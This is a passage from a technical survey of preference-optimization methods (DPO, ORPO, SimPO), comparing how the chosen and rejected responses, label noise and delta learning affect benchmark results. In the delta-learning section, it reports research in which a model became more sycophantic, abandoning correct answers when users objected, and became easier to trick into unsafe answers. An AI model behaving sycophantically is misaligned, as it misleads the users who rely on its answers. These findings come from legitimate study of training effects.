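Bounded-DPO had the highest score in every column and took no longer to train than DPO. But its lead over DPO was 1.6 to 2.5 points, based on single runs. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance alone could shift a score by nearly 2 points. The comparison did not include SimPO.

In a separate test, the 0.5B model was trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback to exaggerate the differences. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, and their combined probability fell steadily as the model moved towards text outside the training data. Adding an SFT loss reversed this fall but drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, and the model drifted almost as far from its starting point as with DPO alone. With common settings, the gradient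 from the SFT loss is at least ten times as large as the gradient from DPO's own term, and the gap widens as the DPO gradient shrinks. The SFT term dominates ORPO in the same way, so overfitting the chosen responses is a bigger concern for ORPO users than suppressing the rejected ones.

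## Experiments that vary the quality of the rejected response

In experiments on rejected responses, "quality" can mean four things: the response's reward model score, how much worse it is than the chosen response, whether it comes from the model in training or another model, and whether it is labeled correctly or is really the better response. Researchers can't easily vary these separately. Replacing a rejected response with a worse one both lowers its score and widens the gap to the chosen response, and taking the replacement from a weaker model also changes its origin.

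Most of the careful experiments use only DPO. No published study seems to compare DPO, ORPO and SimPO while varying only the rejected response, so the evidence on ORPO and SimPO comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Holding the chosen response fixed

The cleanest test keeps the chosen response and changes only the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using five responses per prompt that a reward model ranked from best to worst. (Pre-DPO is by a different Pan.) They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO on different pairings of these responses and averaged three runs for each pairing. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before DPO.

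| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response largely determines the result and that the rejected response has no consistent effect. The second conclusion is too strong, because on UltraFeedback each step down in the quality of the rejected response raised the win rate and the IFEval and MMLU scores. Open Assistant 2 shows no such trend, but it has only 4,603 prompts, compared with 41,633 for UltraFeedback.

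The lower half of the table also confounds the quality of the chosen response with the gap between the two responses, because the rejected response stays at "worst" as the chosen one improves. To separate these effects, the researchers built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, using scores from the same reward model.

| Average score of chosen response | Average gap to rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
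|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With identical chosen responses, a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points on the chat benchmark in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Better chosen responses, with the gap held near 3.5, added 8.7 points on that benchmark but only 3.0 on MMLU and 0.7 on GSM8K.

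The origin of the rejected response mattered more than its score. Mixing in 10% of pairs with rejected responses from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the average score of the chosen responses stayed the same. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, mixing in such pairs added only about 2 points.

### What the best possible DPO policy depends on

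Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses for a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, with the two drawn independently. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the dataset prefers $a$ to $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match these proportions, which happens when the implicit reward equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Solving for the policy gives

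$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds even if the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

This invented example has a good response A, a mediocre one B and a bad one C. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, β is 1, and the chosen responses are A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The table shows the best policy for three mixes of rejected responses.

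| Rejected responses: A | B | C | Best policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 84% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 62% |

Replacing bad rejected responses with mediocre ones hardly matters, and the researchers use this to explain why the quality of rejected responses has a limited effect. How often a good response ends up on the rejected side does matter.

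However, the formula contains only the ratio of the two distributions, so halving how often A is rejected raises A's ratio exactly as much as doubling how often it is chosen. The formula therefore doesn't show that chosen responses dominate in general, and the evidence for that claim comes from the experiments.

Under the formula, the policy can also do better than the chosen responses, contrary to what Pan and colleagues suggest. In the first row of the table, the rejected responses are worse than the reference model's, and the policy gives A 84%, well above A's 60% share of the chosen responses. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so it can only match the chosen responses.

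A second theorem covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. With a small β, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is close to one half for every pair. The gradient term for the rejected responses then averages out to zero, because the policy samples them itself and its probabilities must add up to 1. Training is therefore approximately SFT on the chosen responses, with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiment, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for continued SFT. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

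### An ideal distribution for rejected responses

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to a given target policy $\pi^*$. They assume that the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model, which is roughly true if SFT used those same responses. Their answer is

$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

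They derive it from the information a model gains in moving from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi^*$, but setting $\pi_w=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula for the best DPO policy and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the same result.

The ideal rejected responses overrepresent whatever the target policy should produce less often than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model writes good and bad answers equally often and the target is 80% good. With β = 1, the rejected responses should be 20% good and 80% bad. With β = 0.1, they should be 47% good and 53% bad, which is close to the reference model's own mix. Because a low β magnifies small contrasts, neither the largest possible quality gap between chosen and rejected responses nor the smallest is right in general.

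The formula is hard to use directly because it requires the target policy, which is what training is supposed to find. Won and colleagues tested it on synthetic distributions where they knew the target. They drew rejected responses from the ideal distribution and trained with DPO, ORPO, SimPO and two other losses. DPO came closest to the target at every setting. This confirms the derivation, but it isn't a fair comparison of the losses, because the data satisfied exactly the condition under which DPO is optimal. Each response was a single item with no length, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from length normalisation.

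### Why the worst of many samples is a poor choice

Many developers, like Meng and colleagues, sample several responses from the model and pair the one with the highest reward score with the one with the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that drawing more samples helped only up to a point, even though it should give better chosen responses and clearer contrasts. For Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

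To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They picked the responses with scores closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, plus the highest and lowest, which gives 21 possible pairings. They trained each of four starting models separately on each pairing, which produced 84 trained models. The table shows a partial repeat with 400 samples on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

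| Score of rejected response | Win rate, chosen = highest | Win rate, chosen = μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Only the rejected response changes within each column, yet the win rate varies by up to 21 points. This is far more than in Pan and colleagues' experiments, mainly because the last rows pair the chosen response with one that is nearly as good. When the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, rejected responses anywhere from μ down to μ − 2σ gave almost the same result, so the good region is wide, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that μ − 2σ is the crucial position.

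The more surprising result is the 7-point drop from μ − 2σ to the lowest response. In a separate test with 200 samples, training with rejected responses near μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ gave results about as bad as training with the lowest one. But the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores averages only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response nearest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ is usually the lowest one. These results therefore add little independent evidence.

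The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, since pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. In their mathematical argument, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show that the loss flattens as the gap between scores grows. But DPO uses only which response won, not the scores, so the argument doesn't apply directly. Another possible explanation is that the lowest-scoring responses are oddities, such as broken or off-topic text. Learning to avoid these would be easy and would teach the model little about ordinary answers.

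They recommend using the best of all samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. With this method, win rates on all four models generally rose with the number of samples, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The method still works, as one would expect if rejected responses from a wide range of scores give good results.

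The same paper includes SimPO in one comparison. Trained on the highest and lowest of 400 samples, SimPO reached 44.6% and DPO 42.0%. With five samples, Meng and colleagues reported 53.7% for SimPO and 48.2% for DPO, so SimPO appears to have lost more. But Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% when they trained DPO on five samples themselves, so about half of DPO's apparent loss comes from differences between the two teams' setups. They didn't report a five-sample run for SimPO, so SimPO's sensitivity to extreme pairs is still unknown.

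### Delta learning: a weaker model writes the rejected response

Developers can also skip the scoring and take the rejected response from a smaller model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

The paper's simplest experiment measured how many bold headings a model writes. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. With DPO, the model thus learned to write more headings from examples that all had fewer than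 its own answers. DPO can also overshoot, because the pairs set no upper limit on the number of headings.

The researchers then tested general ability, using the same SFT version of Tülu 3 8B that Pan and colleagues used. A small model wrote all the chosen responses, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks. The Tülu model scored 57.2 before preference training.

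| Training data | Method | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | DPO | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | DPO | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | DPO | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | SimPO | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | DPO | – | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 data used responses from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Pairs from two small models worked equally well. SimPO also improved when trained on these pairs, but by one point less than DPO on average and 8 points less on AlpacaEval 2. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the hyperparameter search for SimPO covered four combinations of β and γ, four learning rates and two dataset sizes.

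The two small models differ in response length as well as ability. In the Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B data, rejected responses averaged 1,318 tokens and chosen ones 777, possibly because the smallest model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to avoid long or repetitive responses.

Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairings of Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training made the model worse in two pairings, where the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses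 are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

They also prove a simplified version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a vector θ that classifies inputs and the ideal classifier is θ*. Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the push and pull cancel. When they disagree, the student moves, and the average movement is in the direction

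$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the stronger teacher and $\theta_r$ the weaker. The stronger teacher is by definition better aligned with θ*, so the difference points partly towards θ* however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' own errors, but with many dimensions these are nearly unrelated to the student's errors and mostly do no harm. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models are far more complicated, and their teachers often share a family and similar mistakes, so the proof explains how delta learning can work without guaranteeing that it will.

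### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* used delta learning because useful examples to imitate had run out. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the reasoning model worse, but DPO with those same traces as chosen responses and traces from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected ones improved it on many tests. For the 7B model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1, but lowered it on MATH, an easier maths test, from 94.4 to 92.4. *Olmo 3* filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, on the reasoning that mistakes in the rejected responses could provide a useful contrast.

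A model trained this way picks up consistent differences between the two teachers, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3 32B did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training the 7B Olmo 3 SFT model on response pairs from these two models raised its rate from 12% to 35%, although the pairs contained no clear examples of the behavior. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

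In the same experiment, ORPO and SimPO made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO, so the rejected responses contributed to the increase in all three methods. This is somewhat surprising for ORPO, whose gradient at λ = 0.1 is close to that of plain SFT. The experiment didn't vary the rejected responses for ORPO or SimPO, so it can't show which method is most sensitive to them.

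Safety training shows the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When Geng and colleagues used the 3B model's responses as the preferred ones, the trained model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered the score less, to 79.1.

### How far the DPO results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they tested different ranges of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Both Xiao and colleagues and Geng and colleagues found that DPO learns little when the gap is very small. Beyond a moderate gap, a worse rejected response brings little or no benefit. Most of the pairs used by Pan and colleagues were in this range, which explains why the rejected response seemed unimportant. Only Xiao and colleagues used the worst of hundreds of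 samples as the rejected response, and performance fell when they did.

The disagreement about chosen responses is harder to resolve. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses kept improving the model, but Geng and colleagues found little further gain once the chosen responses matched the model's own level. Both started from the same checkpoint, so the starting model can't explain the difference.

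But the two teams improved the chosen responses in different ways. The first had a reward model pick the best of several answers to each prompt, which selects individual answers for whatever qualities a judge rates highly. The second switched to a more capable model for all prompts. The teams also used different benchmarks. The large gains from better chosen responses were on AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. Selecting chosen responses with a reward model may therefore help mainly with chat scores. Testing both kinds of improvement on both sets of benchmarks could settle this.

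### Wrong labels

Random label errors weaken the training signal in a simple way. If a share ε of labels is flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proves that flips raise the bound on its method's error by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. The method, rDPO, corrects the loss for a known flip rate. With $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the labels swapped, it trains on

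$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over the random label flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, it multiplies the loss for the labelled order by 1.33 and subtracts a third of the loss for the reverse order. The user has to know or guess ε.

The damage varies between experiments. In *ROPO* (2024), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4%, compared with 5.0% for IPO and 2.4% for the paper's own method. DPO's loss was also poor at identifying the flipped labels. Only about 34% of the pairs in the top fifth by DPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 60% when pairs were ranked by ROPO's loss.

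*Learning Where It Matters* measured how often DPO's implicit reward ranked pairs correctly, using Pythia 2.8B and a human preference dataset. As the share of randomly flipped pairs rose from zero to 40%, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 57.0%. When the flips depended on response length, accuracy dropped to 51.7% at the lowest non-zero rate, barely better than guessing. Errors that follow a pattern are evidently much worse than random ones, because the model can learn the pattern. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate noise. It scored 66.2% without flips and 58.8% with 40% of pairs flipped, so its lead over DPO shrank from 2.9 points to 1.8.

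Some disagreement over labels does no harm. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs of Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, it disagreed with the size-based labels on about 20% of them, but models trained on the two sets of labels averaged 62.9 and 63.4. The disagreements were probably concentrated in pairs of similar quality, where either label is defensible, whereas random flips are just as likely to affect pairs with a clear winner.

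*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with SimPO and three variants of it at two levels of random flipping. The variants correct for noise or adjust β or the margin to the data. Averaged over two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 24.9% and 23.1%, lower than all three variants at both levels. SimPO can therefore be improved on noisy data, but these results don't show whether it is more fragile than DPO.

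There seems to be no comparable test of ORPO, although *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a hint. Its method, TPO, combines a preference loss with an SFT term on a separate "gold" response. TPO was more robust than DPO when judgment noise was added to half or all of the preference pairs, which the paper attributes to the SFT term. This benefit may not carry over to ORPO, because ORPO's SFT term uses the chosen response from the possibly mislabelled pair, while the noise doesn't affect TPO's gold response.

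### Near-tied translations and ARPO

In machine translation, the rejected response is often only slightly worse than the chosen one, since two good translations may differ by a few words. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model on such pairs. The rejected translation came from the model itself, and the chosen one was either a human translation or GPT-4o's correction of the model's attempt. The table shows results for translation from English into six languages, including Finnish, Korean and Georgian. BLEU measures overlap in wording with a human translation, and COMET-22 is a trained measure of translation quality.

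| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| DPO with SFT loss | 23.5 | 90.2 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| SimPO with SFT loss | 23.3 | 89.7 |
| ORPO | 23.0 | 85.8 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 |

DPO and SimPO destroyed the model's ability to translate, while ORPO did moderate damage. Pushing down the probability of the rejected translation also pushes down that of most of the words it shares with the chosen one, a problem the researchers call over-rejection. An SFT loss repaired most of the damage. The difference between the methods is consistent with their gradients, which should push strongly and persistently on near-ties in DPO and SimPO, but weakly in ORPO with a small λ.

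However, SimPO's collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for all their preference training, which is one-twentieth of the lowest value usually used for SimPO and makes the target for an ordinary margin unreachable. The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the rejected translations, so it can't show that the near-ties caused the damage.

Adaptive-rejection preference optimization (ARPO), their own method, weakens the push when the two translations are close. Despite its name, it builds on CPO, not ORPO. CPO is DPO without the reference model and with an added SFT loss. ARPO multiplies the rejected response's term by a factor τ:

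$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tau\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$$\tau=\min\big(e^{\eta z}-1,\;1\big)$$

Here $z$ is the absolute difference between the two average log-probabilities, and η (1.5 in their experiments) sets how quickly the push returns to full strength as $z$ grows. In the worked pair, $z$ is 0.2 and τ is 0.35, so the push has about a third of its full strength. If $z$ were 0.05, τ would be 0.08. When $z$ is above 0.46, τ is 1 and the loss is the same as CPO's.

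Compared with CPO, ARPO raised BLEU from 22.2 to 27.8 and COMET-22 from 90.2 to 90.6. Since the data and the rest of the loss were the same, this is good evidence that penalizing the rejected response less helps on near-ties. However, the factor compares the model's average log-probabilities for the two texts, not the texts themselves. A fluent false answer may have the same average log-probability as a true one, and ARPO would then hardly lower its probability. This matters less in translation, where both responses usually have nearly the same meaning, than it would in open-ended chat.

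### A better ranking model for all three methods

Only one experiment improves the preference data for DPO, ORPO and SimPO while keeping other conditions similar. Meng and colleagues built pairs from Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses, initially ranking them with PairRM and later with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. The table gives the length-controlled win rates, compared with 26.0% before preference training.

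| Method | Ranked by PairRM | Ranked by ArmoRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 7.9 points |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 38.1% | 9.6 points |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 9.0 points |

The new ranking changed the chosen and rejected responses together, so these gains can't measure sensitivity to rejected responses. It also corrected labels and probably changed the gaps between the paired responses. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that better chosen responses account for most of DPO's gain, but nobody has run the equivalent test for ORPO or SimPO.

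The three gains are within 2 points of each other, about as much as chance could produce, so the data don't show that one method needs good rankings much more than the others. ORPO's improvement over the starting model grew nearly fivefold, from 2.5 points to 12.1, while DPO's and SimPO's grew by about half. That would make sense if ORPO learns mainly by imitating the chosen responses, because a better ranking model gives it better answers to imitate. A direct test would keep ArmoRM's chosen responses, swap in PairRM's rejected ones, and retrain with all three methods.

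## Head-to-head comparisons and why they disagree

Published comparisons rank DPO, ORPO and SimPO in nearly every possible order. ORPO outperforms DPO in the ORPO paper but does worse than DPO in the SimPO paper. SimPO leads on most chat benchmarks but falls slightly behind on maths. In one study, SimPO ranks last with a small model and first with a larger one from the same family.

### ORPO against DPO in the ORPO paper

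Hong and colleagues made their most controlled comparison on OPT, a family of small open models. They trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human labels, and on UltraFeedback. DPO started from a model trained with SFT on the chosen responses, while ORPO started from the base model. They judged the responses with a reward model they had trained on the same preference data, and the table shows how often it scored ORPO's response higher.

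| Model | HH-RLHF: over SFT | HH-RLHF: over DPO | UltraFeedback: over SFT | UltraFeedback: over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 73.2% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 80.5% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 57.8% |

ORPO's win rate over DPO rises with model size on both datasets, which Hong and colleagues present as a trend in ORPO's favor. But ORPO's lead over SFT shrinks with model size on HH-RLHF, and it should grow if ORPO were improving with size.

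The two columns for each dataset also allow a rough estimate of DPO's win rate over SFT, because in the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of winning add up along a chain of opponents. On HH-RLHF, the estimate is about 88% with the smallest model and 59% with the largest. On UltraFeedback, it is about 74% and 62%. The trend therefore seems to come mostly from DPO doing worse as the models grow. DPO used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, and those settings may have suited the largest model least.

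The results for bigger models are harder to interpret. On Phi-2, ORPO reached a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 6.4% and DPO 0.8%. On Llama 2 7B, Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of a model trained with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and they count this as support for ORPO. But they could not evaluate the SFT model's outputs either, so the training had failed before DPO began. The result shows a practical advantage of ORPO, which has no separate SFT stage that can go wrong, but not that its loss is better than DPO's.

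For Mistral 7B, the ORPO paper compares ORPO with Zephyr, a Mistral model that another team had trained with SFT and DPO, rather than with a DPO model trained for the paper. ORPO scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and the better of two Zephyr versions scored 11.0%, each with a standard error of about one point. Training ORPO on a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback raised its score to 12.2%, a gain larger than the difference between ORPO and Zephyr.

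Hong and colleagues also measured diversity, which most later comparisons leave out. They sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and computed the cosine similarity between responses, which is higher when they are more alike and at most 1. Phi-2's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Across different prompts, the averages were 0.52 for ORPO and 0.60 for DPO. ORPO's responses were thus more specific to each prompt but varied less when the model answered the same prompt again.

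### SimPO's lead on chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues tuned all three methods on four starting models, and SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on each. The table gives that win rate first and the Arena-Hard win rate second.

| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% / 1.3% | 15.1% / 10.4% | 14.7% / 7.0% | 21.5% / 16.6% |
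| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% / 12.6% | 26.8% / 16.3% | 24.5% / 20.8% | 32.1% / 21.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% / 3.3% | 18.2% / 15.9% | 12.2% / 10.8% | 22.0% / 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% / 22.3% | 40.3% / 32.6% | 28.5% / 25.8% | 44.7% / 33.8% |

ORPO trails DPO on the length-controlled win rate in every setting, by margins ranging from 0.4 points on Mistral-Base to 11.8 on Llama-3-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, however, ORPO beats DPO and almost matches SimPO in the Mistral-Instruct setting. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard ranges from 1.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct to 7.5 on Llama-3-Base.

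Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard, which has no length correction here, favors long responses. CPO beat SimPO there on Mistral-Instruct with responses that were 50% longer on average. Length may also have contributed to SimPO's lead over DPO, since SimPO's responses were usually longer.

DPO and SimPO score nearly the same on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Their scores differ by 0.3 points on Mistral-Instruct and by 0.1 or less elsewhere.

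The learning-rate limit of 1 × 10⁻⁶ probably put ORPO at a disadvantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues later used the full ORPO loss to train an SFT model at three rates up to the same limit and a base model at rates up to 1 × 10⁻⁵. The highest rate worked best in both cases, so an even higher one might have done better. But a higher rate alone would probably not have been enough for ORPO to match DPO, since ORPO at 1 × 10⁻⁵ still finished almost 9 points behind in their experiment.

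On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' responses, Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th place after SimPO training and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This is good evidence that SimPO's gains aren't just an artifact of automated judges. It doesn't show that people prefer SimPO to DPO, because the leaderboard didn't include a DPO-trained version of the model.

### Repeats of the SimPO comparison

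Several teams have since repeated parts of this comparison while testing their own methods. The table lists their length-controlled win rates for the two Instruct settings, including results from IRPO and ξ-DPO, whose methods appeared earlier. *AlphaPO* (2025) proposes a SimPO variant with a differently shaped reward, and *ConfPO* (2025) proposes training only on selected tokens.

| Source of the scores | Mistral-Instruct: DPO | Mistral-Instruct: SimPO | Llama-3-Instruct: DPO | Llama-3-Instruct: SimPO |
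|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 26.8% | 32.1% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| *AlphaPO* | 22.0% | 29.7% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| *ConfPO* | 36.1% | 37.0% | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| IRPO | 25.4% | 32.8% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| ξ-DPO | 20.3% | 30.2% | 40.2% | 43.8% |

SimPO is ahead in all ten comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.9 points. That is fairly convincing for these setups, but the repeats aren't independent of the original. They use the same starting models and the same kind of data, for which Meng and colleagues had already published good SimPO settings.

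Mistral-Instruct scores in the DPO column range from 20.3% to 36.1%, a much wider spread than the usual gap between DPO and SimPO. Comparing one paper's SimPO score with another paper's DPO score could therefore make either method look better.

*ConfPO* shows how much of this variation can come from scoring. It retrained SimPO but used the same DPO and ORPO models as Meng and colleagues. On Mistral-Instruct, DPO's score still rose from 26.8% to 36.1% and ORPO's from 24.5% to 32.0%. The most likely cause is that *ConfPO* configured the GPT-4 Turbo judge differently from AlpacaEval 2's default, although differences in how the models generated their responses could also contribute. The ranking also changed on Mistral-Base, where ORPO went from 0.4 points behind DPO to 0.6 points ahead.

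The evidence for SimPO is weaker on Arena-Hard. In *AlphaPO*, DPO scored 34.1% on Llama-3-Instruct and SimPO 32.8%, and in another setting DPO led by 60.7% to 59.0%. When ArmoRM labeled Llama-3-Instruct's responses, SimPO appears to have won by 35.4% to 33.4%. But the 95% confidence interval printed for DPO is 35.5% to 38.0%, which excludes DPO's score, so one of these numbers must be a misprint. If the interval is right, DPO led there too. *Triple Preference Optimization* also reports Arena-Hard results that differ considerably from Meng and colleagues', and attributes the difference to the choice of judge model.

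### ORPO with a separate SFT stage and its own β

Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to compare the preference losses without the other differences between the methods. They started every method from the same kind of SFT model, and removed the SFT term from ORPO's loss. They also gave ORPO a β inside the sigmoid, as DPO and SimPO have:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

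Setting β to 1 gives ORPO's original preference term. A lower β makes the updates shrink more slowly as the model comes to favor the chosen response over the rejected one. At a log odds ratio of 4, for example, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is 0.02 with β = 1 and 0.12 with β = 0.5.

The separate SFT stage had already raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%. In a second setup, with an SFT model trained on UltraChat, tuning β added another 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate by 7.0 points. The best β in the chat and summary tasks was between 0.2 and 0.7, so ORPO's fixed value of 1 had made the updates shrink too early.

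The tuned methods had similar scores. In the table, GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the maths scores are averages over six benchmarks with checkable answers.

| Task and model | SFT only | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 19.0% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| Maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 29.7% | 28.9% |
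| Maths, Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 31.5% |

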